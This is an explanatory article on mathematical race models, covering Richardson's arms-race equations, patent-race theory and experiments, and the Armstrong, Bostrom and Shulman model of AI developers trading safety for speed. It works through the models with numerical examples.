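# Finish Lines in AI Race Models: Progress Toward a Decisive Threshold

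## What does a race model keep count of?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have used small mathematical models to describe the competition among companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence. Many of these models treat the competition as a race in which rivals make progress toward a goal, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the first to reach it collects most or all of the reward. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the work people do, though researchers disagree about what would count. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the goal is attractive because large groups of such systems working together could greatly speed up economic and technological progress.

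"Race" has an older use in "arms race", which is modeled with a different kind of mathematics. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, wrote equations for the weapons that two hostile powers build up in response to each other. His equations have no finish line. Because both kinds of model are called race models, it is easy to apply a conclusion from one to the other without noticing. Checking what is counted in each model is a good way to avoid this.

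A race model keeps count of state variables, the quantities that change over time and on which the players' choices depend. In a model of two AI firms, these might be the capability of each firm's best system, measured on a single scale. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses three state variables, which are the capability of each firm and a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can support. In most of the paper's analysis, a firm that knows these three numbers needs to know nothing else about the past to decide how fast to develop.

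### Richardson's two equations

Richardson began trying to put the causes of war into equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The version that later writers use tracks the arms of two countries, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's stock of arms changes, and it is the sum of three terms. The term ky is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the other side has, the faster this side adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the slowing effect of the cost of maintaining a large stock and of public complaint about that cost, so it grows with the country's own arms. The constant g is grievance, which does not depend on weapons and can be negative if the country is content with its neighbour. The second equation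 has the same form for the other country, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

If two identical countries have k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10 and both start with no arms, their stocks stay equal, so we can replace y with x and the first equation becomes dx/dt = 10 − 0.5x. Each stock initially grows by 10 per unit of time, but its growth slows to 5 when it reaches 10 and stops at 20. A country that began with 50 would reduce its arms until it had 20. The build-up therefore has a limit, though it is higher than the 10 each country would hold if it ignored its rival.

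If k rises to 1.2 and everything else stays the same, the equation becomes dx/dt = 10 + 0.2x, and growth speeds up as the stock rises. Each side holds about 320 after ten units of time and about 2,700 after twenty. The equation still has an equilibrium, at x = −50, but a country that is adding arms moves away from it.

When the two countries differ, their arms stocks settle if ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as a comparison of self-restraint (a times b) with mutual fear (k times l). Because the condition compares products, strong fear in one country is not enough by itself to cause a runaway race. For example, if the first country reacts at 1.2 and the second at 0.5, with a = b = 1 and both grievances at 10, the stocks settle at 55 and 37.5. Grievances affect where the stocks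 settle, but not whether they do. Even if neither country has a grievance, any positive stock of arms will start a runaway race if kl is larger than ab. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression is really this kind of defensiveness.

Delay can upset a balance that would otherwise hold. Faria and Martynyuk calculate how late the two sides can respond to the rival's stock and their own before the balance becomes unstable. For the numbers above (k = 0.5, a = 1), their formula gives a limit of about 1.05 units of time. With longer delays, the stocks swing more and more widely around 20, even though ab is well above kl.

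It is unclear how well these equations describe real countries. Richardson tested them on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The lecture *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his plot of the yearly increase against the total. The points fell very nearly on a straight line whose slope implied a runaway, but there were only four of them. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that spending can grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, with no reaction to a rival, and that later statistical work has found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. Even the better-supported case of India and Pakistan from 1962 seems to have broken down after 1997. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951)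 warned that treating large groups of people this way is a caricature, and described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Unlike competitors in a race, the two sides in Richardson's model are not trying to win. They react to each other, and those reactions determine how their stocks change. In 1951 Richardson counted three great arms races, two of which had ended in war, but his equations include neither war nor any other end point. Equations of this family are still in use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a coupled pair to AI used for attack and for defence, with a boundary between the starting points that lead to containment and those that lead to runaway.

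### Adding a finish line

In a race in the strict sense, rivals accumulate progress, the game ends when one of them reaches a set level, called the finish line, and what each receives depends on the order of arrival. In the simple version in Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, two players compete for an indivisible prize, and the first to the line gets it. *Against racing to AGI* also holds that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Its candidate for the goal in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

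The reward at the finish line is a terminal prize, which a player receives once. If the first to arrive gets all of it and the others get nothing, the race is winner-take-all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes close to this for AGI. The game stops when one player deploys, and the loser keeps a share S of the market, but the expected value of S is about zero. A flow payoff is one that a player receives continuously, based on the level it has reached, the way a firm earns revenue from the AI model it currently sells. A race model can include both kinds of reward.

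When players compete for a prize, each has to choose how hard to try. Modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. Working at full speed costs 20, working slowly costs nothing, the faster one wins, and equal speeds give each an even chance. If both go fast, each expects 50 − 20 = 30. A developer that slowed down alone would lose and get 0, so both going fast is a Nash equilibrium. Both would be better off going slowly, at 50 each, but either one could then speed up alone and collect 80. Smith notes that game theorists have long treated arms races in this way too, as a choice between arming and not arming. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, "equilibrium" means only that the stocks have stopped changing.

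Many races also have no visible finish line. A laboratory looking for a discovery does not know how much work remains. Economists model such races with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of success in the first year is about 18 per cent. After five years with no success, the chance for the sixth year is still about 18 per cent, because past work in this model does not bring the discovery nearer.

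In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the economist Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) models a race in which past work can count. Each firm's hazard rate has two parts, one that depends on current effort and one that depends on accumulated knowledge. Without the second part, the model becomes the older "memoryless" race, which has an end and a prize but hardly any progress to keep count of, because a firm that has worked for ten years has no advantage over one that has just started.

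### Ninety against eighty

In a race model with a finish line, the value of a lead depends on how near the line is. Suppose two rivals stand at 90 and 80 on some scale. In a stock model, the lead is 10 units, the same as it would be at 30 and 20. If the finish line is at 100, the leader has 10 units left and the laggard has 20, so the laggard must move twice as fast as the leader to tie. At 30 and 20, the remaining distances would be 70 and 80, and the laggard would need to go only about 14 per cent faster. At 98 and 88, it would need to go six times as fast.

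In Richardson's model a lead has no such value, and in the symmetric case it does not even last. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks at the rate a + k. With a = 1 and k = 0.5, a gap of 10 falls to about 2.2 after one unit of time, because the side with fewer arms has more to fear and less to maintain. The gap shrinks even faster when k = 1.2, although both stocks then grow without limit. The gap can grow only if the two sides have different constants.

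Much of this comes from decay. In a stock model, the fatigue terms a and b are the only restraint. If both are zero, ab is zero, and any mutual fear at all causes a runaway. In a race, progress usually lasts. A firm that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps the capability it has and can resume from there. Doraszelski does allow for decay in a race, because organisations forget what they know when staff leave. Decay sets a runner back, but as long as somebody keeps running fast enough to reach the line, it cannot bring the contest to rest short of the prize, as it brings Richardson's two countries to rest at 20.

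The models also differ in what accumulates, although this difference is less clear-cut than the rest. Richardson's x and y can be warships, budgets or numbers of warheads, and Smith points out that the two sides need not hold the same thing, since castle builders once raced against makers of siege engines. The rival's stock is in the equation because it is a threat at every moment. Progress toward a finish line matters mostly for what it will bring at the end, and both sides have to be measured on one scale to tell which is first. Weapons can at least be counted, but for AI someone has to decide what the units are.

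How much a lead helps also depends on how chance enters the race. If both rivals move at the same steady speed toward a line at 100, a rival at 90 is certain to beat one at 80. If instead each rival's hazard rate is proportional to its accumulated knowledge, and the stocks stay at 90 and 80, the leader makes the discovery first with probability 90/170, or about 53 per cent. In a memoryless race with equal effort, the lead gives no advantage, and each rival has a 50 per cent chance.

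The term "race" is also applied to models with no finish line. In the experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play companies developing AI. In each round, a company chooses between a safe step, which adds 1 to its progress, and an unsafe one, which adds 1.5. Both companies collect payoffs along the way, and whoever is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a terminal prize of 100. No level of progress can end the game sooner. Fudenberg and Koh call it "racing" when a firm develops at full speed, but their model has no finish line or terminal prize. Each firm earns a flow payoff that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, until an AI accident that destroys value ends both firms' profits. A given gap in capability always produces the same ratio between the two firms' profits, however far along they are.

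Some models do not track progress at all. Fudenberg and Koh classify the well-known one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman as a static game, in which each team makes its decision only once. The model draws the teams' capabilities once, instead of representing years of work, and then ranks the teams. This makes the mathematics far easier and is enough to study how much care a team will give up to come first. But no team in such a model ever learns that it is behind, so the model cannot show a laggard speeding up or giving up, or a leader easing off.

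## How do rivals behave when the first to finish takes the prize?

A model can show a laggard speeding up or giving up only if the rivals move more than once and learn something about each other during the race. Economists have been building such models since about 1980, mostly to study patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets the exclusive right to sell it. A patent does not stop every imitator, but a firm that finishes a day late can still lose most of the reward, so patents are a fairly good real example of a winner-take-all finish line. The models' predictions about what a laggard will do conflict, mostly because the models treat the firms' past progress differently.

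### When past effort does not count

The memoryless race comes from work by Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) and Jennifer Reinganum (1981). Suppose firm A has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and firm B has 0.25. A is twice as likely as B to finish first, so it has a two-thirds chance of the prize. Only about one race in 1,800 would still be undecided after ten years, but even then A would have a two-thirds chance of winning and the expected wait for a discovery would be sixteen months, as on the first day.

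In this race, a head start helps A only if A makes the discovery before B begins. The chance of that is 39 per cent if A starts a year earlier.

Neither firm has reason to react to how long the other has been working, so each keeps spending at the same rate until one of them succeeds. Reinganum showed that it makes no difference whether the firms fix their spending plans in advance or decide as they go. The firms still overspend. Doraszelski explains that each dollar brings a firm closer to winning and its rival closer to losing. A firm that ignores its rival's loss will spend more than the two would choose if they decided together.

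In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that a contest like this is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

### A month's head start

In the first model that Fudenberg and colleagues propose instead, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on the research, so past work still helps. Firms can stay in or drop out, but they cannot work faster than a fixed pace. The prize is large enough for one firm to profit from doing the research alone, but too small for two firms to profit if both keep going until one succeeds.

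Suppose that A starts a month before B. Early on, each firm spends more than it can expect to gain because its hazard rate is still low, and it continues only for the sake of better odds later. If both continue, A eventually has enough experience for the rest of the race to be profitable even against a rival. From then on A will certainly stay, and B, still a month behind, expects to lose money by competing with it, so B quits.

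Both firms can work this out at the start. B knows it would be paying for the unprofitable early stretch of a race it was going to abandon, so it never enters, and A does the research alone. This holds however short A's head start is. B stays out even when it would have had almost the same chance as A of making the discovery at any moment, because it has no way of becoming the favourite. The four economists call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

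The head start determines which firm leaves the race only because neither firm can credibly commit to staying in. If B could commit to staying in whatever happened, A would leave instead.

Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race over a fixed distance. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition changes its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish line, how much it values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, so a player that starts further back may still win. They concluded that if the model fits patent races, the potential competition a firm faces may matter little or not at all.

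### Two steps behind

The reason a trailing firm quits is easier to follow when the race consists of steps. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's choice only when the period ends. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one. The first firm to cross the finish line wins. If both cross in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

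Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If the leader has one step left and the laggard has three, the laggard cannot finish in time, so it quits. If the laggard has two steps left, it can tie by taking a double step, as long as the leader takes only a single one. But a leader that expected a chase would take a double step too, and win. If the leader always did this, the laggard would give up, and the leader would be paying 3 for a double step when a single step costing 1 would be enough to win.

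In the only equilibrium, each rival chooses at random, so the other can't predict its move. With these numbers, the leader takes the single step, which requires less spending, 30 per cent of the time, and the laggard tries to catch up 20 per cent of the time. When it tries, the laggard spends 3 for a 30 per cent chance of a tie worth 10, so on average it gains nothing.

Now suppose the leader has two steps left and the laggard has four. At best, the laggard takes a double step, at a cost of 3, while the leader takes a single one. The laggard would then be one step behind with the leader one step from the finish, a position we have just found to be worth nothing, so it quits now. The same argument works when the leader has three steps left, then four, and so on back to the start. A firm that is two or more steps behind therefore drops out at once, and the leader finishes at the cheapest pace.

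When two firms are level with six steps left, both take double steps all the way. Each pays 9 for an even chance of winning 20, so its expected profit is 1. A firm with a clear lead and six steps left would take single steps, pay 6 and keep 14. This is why a leader will spend more to keep its lead than a laggard will spend to catch up. The leader would lose 13 if the rival drew level, while the laggard would gain 1 and would have to spend 3 to do it.

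A firm that is far behind quits even if the prize is larger. Raising the prize from 20 to 40 makes tied firms race at full speed from twelve steps before the finish instead of six, but a firm two steps behind still quits.

A laggard stays in the race because it hopes to become the favourite. In the step race this hope comes from secrecy, since a firm one step behind can draw level only because the leader does not see its double step until it is over. If the firms could observe each other twice as often, a laggard would stay in only when it was half as far behind. With constant monitoring, any lead would make the other firms drop out.

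Luck can have the same effect. Suppose the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable product. A firm that is behind in the first stage may still make the preliminary invention first, which is leapfrogging in the full sense. Its prospects are then better than the old leader's, and the old leader may be the one to quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, a firm that starts behind may stay out, work until a certain date and then give up, or keep going to the end.

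### A lead near the line and far from it

When every step depends on luck, a lead improves a firm's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose that two firms are equally likely to complete the next step, whatever has happened so far. If the leader has one step left and the laggard has two, the laggard wins only by completing the next two steps. It has a one-in-four chance of doing so, so the leader wins 75 per cent of the time. If the leader has five steps left and the laggard has six, the race will be over by the time the firms have completed ten more steps between them, and the leader wins if at least five of the ten are its own. That happens in 638 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten steps, or about 62 per cent.

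| Steps the leader has left | Leader's chance with a one-step lead | Leader's chance with a two-step lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% |
| 20 | 56% | 62% |
| 50 | 54% | 58% |

Far from the line, a small lead is worth little more than no lead, as in the memoryless race.

These odds assume that nobody changes pace. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, *Racing with Uncertainty*, each step takes a random amount of time and the firms choose how much to spend on it. According to Doraszelski, the laggard in this model and others like it spends less than the leader. The gap therefore tends to widen, which economists call increasing dominance, and the leader wins more often than the table shows.

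A firm nearer the finish line has more reason to spend, partly because it has less left to pay for. Suppose a race has two stages, the prize is 100, and the last stage costs 30. A firm that has completed the first stage will gain 100 by completing the second. A firm still in the first stage will gain only 70 by completing it, because it must still pay for the last stage.

Overall, the firms spend heavily for a short time while they are close together. The one that pulls ahead then finishes the work over a long period, mostly unchallenged.

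### Laggards that fight back

Doraszelski thought that preemption, in which a lead makes rivals give up, did not look much like real competition. One of his examples is the race to sequence the human genome. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which was well ahead. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace during 1999, but Celera completed a draft in 2000, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner. Celera's entry despite the project's lead is evidence against preemption. The case is weaker evidence that laggards work harder, because it was the leader that sped up in response to its rival.

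His other example fits that idea more closely. When the chip maker Transmeta introduced a processor with very low power consumption in 2000, Intel, which was behind on this measure, promised to match Transmeta within about a year and then overtake it. He also cites studies of the disk-drive and high-end computer industries in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to innovate than the leaders did.

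In his own model the leader can ease off, because the knowledge it has already accumulated may produce the discovery anyway. The laggard has less knowledge to rely on and spends more. In one of his simulations the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard outspends the leader throughout, and the gap narrows. The laggard wins 14 per cent of the races that end almost immediately and 28 per cent of all races, which is low enough for the leader to ease off safely.

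The model has no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved it numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. In half of them, each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate, and the laggard always spent more than the leader. In the other half, each extra unit adds more than the one before. The laggard outspent the leader from every starting position in only 13 per cent of these combinations, because it often had to build up some knowledge before it was worth chasing the leader.

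The two groups of models differ over whether past research can substitute for current research. In a step race it cannot, since a firm that completes nine steps out of ten and then stops will never finish. In Doraszelski's race a firm that stops still has some chance of a discovery. He points out that if past research were useless without current research, his results would probably move back toward increasing dominance. Which assumption is right presumably depends on the kind of research. Doraszelski's model fits a laboratory waiting for results from experiments it has already started, while a step race fits a firm that still has to build the last component.

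A laggard can also respond by taking more risk. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), each of two contestants can advance at a steady speed, make a risky move with a random result, or drop out. Only the contestant that is ahead can win, and it does so at a constant hazard rate. The laggard always chooses the risky move for as long as it stays in, however poor the move is on average.

Suppose the follower is three units behind. If both contestants move steadily, it will stay three behind until the leader wins. A gamble that sets the follower back one unit on average, but sometimes moves it forward five, gives it a chance. If the gamble goes badly, the follower can quit, having lost very little. The leader would risk its position for nothing by taking the same gamble, so it plays safe.

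The leader gambles if the risky move is much better than steady progress. If the move is only somewhat better, Liu finds that the leader uses it only when the laggard is close to dropping out, because a good result then ends the contest and a bad one still leaves the leader well ahead. If the risky move offers no advantage on average and the randomness shrinks to nothing, the laggard quits at the slightest gap, as in the models of the 1980s. These results concern gambles that risk only the gambler's own progress, unlike skimping on safety.

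### Ninety-four people and a line at sixteen points

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested the step race in a laboratory. The 94 participants each ran ten races, 470 in all, facing one randomly chosen opponent per race. In each round a player invested 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research. Players could see all of their opponent's earlier choices. Some races started level, and others started with one player two or four points ahead. Players began near zero in long races and near eight in short ones.

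The theory for this game is close to that of Fudenberg and colleagues. Level players should both invest 2 per round. A player two or more points behind should invest nothing, and the leader should then invest 1 per round until it finishes.

Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. As predicted, level players invested the most on average, about 1.7 points a round, followed by leaders at 1.5 and laggards at 0.9. But laggards often kept investing when the theory predicted they would quit. At a gap of two points, they invested the maximum 61 per cent of the time and nothing only 21 per cent of the time. Leaders, who could have invested less, invested the maximum 73 per cent of the time. At a gap of four, laggards invested nothing 53 per cent of the time, and at five or more their choices matched the theory about 94 per cent of the time. Over all the rounds, 62.4 per cent of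 choices matched the theory.

The participants gave up, but later than the theory predicts. One reason may be that a futile chase cost little, because a maximum investment was 20 Canadian cents and the prize was worth 5 dollars. Inexperience also played a part, since choices were closer to the theory in the second half of each session.

In long races that began with a gap of two, this extra competition cost the pairs about 20 per cent of the joint profit they could have made, whereas the theory predicts no loss. In long races that began level, they lost 27 per cent, less than the predicted 38 per cent, because one player often pulled ahead by chance or by choice and competition then eased.

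The effect of distance from the finish line is less clear. In theory, only the gap between rivals matters. Kassab and Xie found that players invested more on average in short races, but only in sessions that began with short races, so the order of play may explain the difference. Waste was consistently lower in the short races. Players also invested more after a round in which both had received the extra point, which Kassab and Xie interpret as an incentive effect. But players received that point only when both had invested, so the result may partly reflect that neither player in those pairs had given up yet.

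Other experiments have supported the theory less. According to Kassab and Xie, Daniel Zizzo tested the 1987 Harris and Vickers model in 2002 and found that leaders did not invest more than laggards, and that investment did not respond to the gap as predicted. A 2005 experiment by Damiano Silipo let players do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish line.

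### Choosing where the line goes

In the races discussed so far, nobody chooses the finish line. In a patent race it is partly chosen, because someone has to decide how much an inventor must do before receiving a patent. A drug company, for example, can patent a drug before showing that it is safe or that it works.

In *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002) model two firms competing to develop an invention that takes a fixed number of stages, say five. A patent office chooses the stage at which the race ends and the size of the prize, as a share of the invention's total benefit to society. When one firm reaches that stage, the other has to leave, and the winner completes the remaining stages alone and receives the prize when the work is finished. The office can also skip the race and give the project to one of the firms at random.

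The winner slows down once its win is secure. In one simulated race, a firm with twice its rival's costs gets ahead by luck, and the two then reach the third stage together in the tenth period. The higher-cost firm wins the patent on a coin toss and sharply reduces its effort for the last two stages. An early finish line therefore produces intense competition followed by slow work, while a late one keeps both firms working hard but makes them duplicate more work.

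The best place for the finish line depends largely on how much it costs society to reward the winner. If the reward costs nothing and the two firms are equally efficient, the best policy in the five-stage case is to have no race and give one firm the project, with a prize equal to the full benefit of the invention. The firm's interests then match society's, and a rival would only duplicate its work. But prizes usually have a cost, because a monopolist charges high prices or because taxes distort the economy. If each unit of prize wastes a quarter of a unit, the best policy is to run the race through all five stages with a prize of only 10 per cent of the benefit, because competition then provides the motivation that a larger prize otherwise would.

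A race can also sort stronger firms from weaker ones, which matters if the patent office cannot see their costs. A weaker firm is less likely to win a long race by luck, but if it falls too far behind, it stops trying, and the stronger firm can take its time. Judd and colleagues find that the office sometimes does better by moving the finish line closer, so that the weaker firm remains a threat. When one firm's costs are twice the other's and each unit of prize creates a full unit of waste, the best finish line is at the third of five stages.

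If the office cares only about what consumers gain and ignores what the firms spend, it always holds a race and offers smaller prizes. These results come from computed examples with two firms, in which the office knows how hard each stage is, so they are more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for deciding where to put a real finish line.

Firms partly control where a patent race ends, because each decides when to file. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), an invention keeps improving for some time after the first breakthrough, though more and more slowly. A firm that waits will have something better to patent, but it cannot see whether its rivals have had the same breakthrough, and any of them could file first and end the race. Fear of this can make firms file before the invention is as developed as it should be. Other pressures encourage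 delay. For instance, a firm that waits takes no account of what its rivals are spending in the meantime.

Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to figures for American seed breeding in the late 1980s to see which pressure is stronger in a real industry. Fear of being beaten to the patent office was stronger, and the best research time in the model was 43 per cent longer than the one the firms chose. Weaker patents raised welfare in the model by 46 per cent, mostly because the industry could then support only two competitors instead of four. With the number of competitors held fixed, the gain was 5 per cent. They could not observe how fast a new seed improves with further work, so they inferred it from research times and rates of return.

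## Why would a team cut safety to finish first?

A firm that hurries in a patent race mostly risks its own money, but when a firm speeds up work on a dangerous technology by taking less care, other people also suffer if something goes wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this choice in the race to create the first powerful AI, and many later models borrow from it.

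In the model, n teams compete to build AI first. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6. If they choose the same safety level, A wins. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.4, A scores 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8) and B scores 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). B then wins, and its AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

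A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e, called enmity, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Abandoning every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little more than a tenth of full safety. If μ is 10, two teams are on average 3.3 points apart, which is more than the one point a team can gain by giving up all safety.

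### What the teams know

How much care the teams take depends on what they know when they choose their safety level s. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut gains it ε × se/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

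s = μ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The cutting stops before safety reaches zero because the prize shrinks as everyone becomes less careful. A victory that will probably end in disaster is hardly worth stealing.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both took full care. At μ = 2, both teams take full care and the risk is zero.

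Suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose by cutting safety, and safety rises with capability. With two teams, suppose the rival sets its safety at a fixed fraction k of its capability, so its score is 1 − k times its capability. A team with capability x that cuts its safety by ε overtakes any rival up to ε/(1 − k) stronger, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). Winning instead of the rival is worth se, as before, or kxe if the team follows the same rule. The added risk reduces the team's expected payoff by ε times its existing chance of winning, x/μ. The gain and loss are equal when ke = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, the fraction is 1/(en − e + 1).

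With e = 1, each of two teams therefore sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of μ, so its safety averages one-third of μ. That makes the risk of disaster 2/3 when μ = 1 and 1/3 when μ = 2.

Both figures are worse than those for ignorant teams, because learning its own strength never makes a team more careful. The strongest team the draw can produce sets its safety at μ/2, the level an ignorant team would choose, and every weaker team chooses a lower level.

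In the last case, every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can lose, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Winning is better if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which means s is more than Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

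At that level, the second team is indifferent between losing and cutting its safety enough to win. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. To win, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and a victory that succeeds one time in five is also worth 0.2. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. At 0.3, the leader would still win but would take unnecessary risk.

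Two teams are on average a third of μ apart, so at μ = 1 and e = 1 the leader's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. At μ = 2 the lead is at least 1 a quarter of the time, and the leader then takes full care. The risk averaged over all draws falls to 5/12.

| Risk of disaster at e = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
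| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 43/64 |

In the first row, the risk is the same with private and public knowledge, but it arises in different races. When capabilities are private, the danger is a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker. When capabilities are public, the danger is that the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. At μ = 10, with two teams and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with private knowledge and 9.7 per cent with public knowledge.

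Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance was fairly realistic for AI research in 2013, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They called the extra risk from knowledge an information hazard. Secrecy is not always best, though, because whether private or public knowledge carries less risk also depends on the enmity between groups.

### Friendlier teams and more teams

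Lower enmity (e) always makes the race safer. When no capabilities are known or all of them are, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams at μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 1/2 to zero if no capabilities are known, and from 2/3 to 5/12 if all of them are.

Lowering enmity reduces risk much less when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering enmity to 0.1 leaves a risk of 39 per cent in this case, compared with 10 per cent if capabilities are public. A weak team wins only against a weaker rival, which would take even less care, so the weak team prefers to win even though it hardly minds losing. If the two teams could see each other's capabilities, the weaker one would accept defeat by a leader that took reasonable care. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest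 that teams share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keep it private otherwise. They also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. At μ = 2 and e = 1, two ignorant teams take full care. With five, each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. The five teams choose s = 2/5, and the risk is 3/5. When capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five.

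With private knowledge, adding teams has two opposite effects. Each team takes less care because it has more rivals to beat, but the winner of a larger field is likely to be stronger, and stronger teams take more care. The second effect is larger when μ is high. At enmity e = 1, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 7.3, and at that crossover the risk is about 2.5 per cent. At e = 0.5, the crossover is at a μ of about 3.8 and the risk there is about 5 per cent. When enmity is very low, the risk at the crossover can still be high, about 26 per cent at e = 0.1. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in special conditions, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

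### What a single draw leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams cutting safety little by little as their rivals do the same. Their equations give the safety levels at which the cutting would stop, but don't model the successive cuts, because each team chooses only once and its capability never changes.

Staying in the race costs nothing in this model. In the patent races that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, a firm that was far enough behind saved its money by quitting, and the leader could then slow down. Here the second team never quits, so the leader has to guard against it until the end. If racing were expensive, some close races might be safer than the model suggests, because the second team would leave. Teams can also change their safety choices during a race with many steps.

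The size of the risk also depends on two other assumptions. First, any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up one point of score. If nobody knew how to make an AI safe, even a leader with a huge margin would sometimes cause a disaster. Second, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove this certainty. They model two states that want a powerful military technology, and they use a contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' scores into each one's chance of winning. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

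exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 5 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues. The limit also shows what the second team does when capabilities are public. It sets its safety at (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the example with a lead of 0.2. This makes the two scores equal, and a leader that took any more care would lose.

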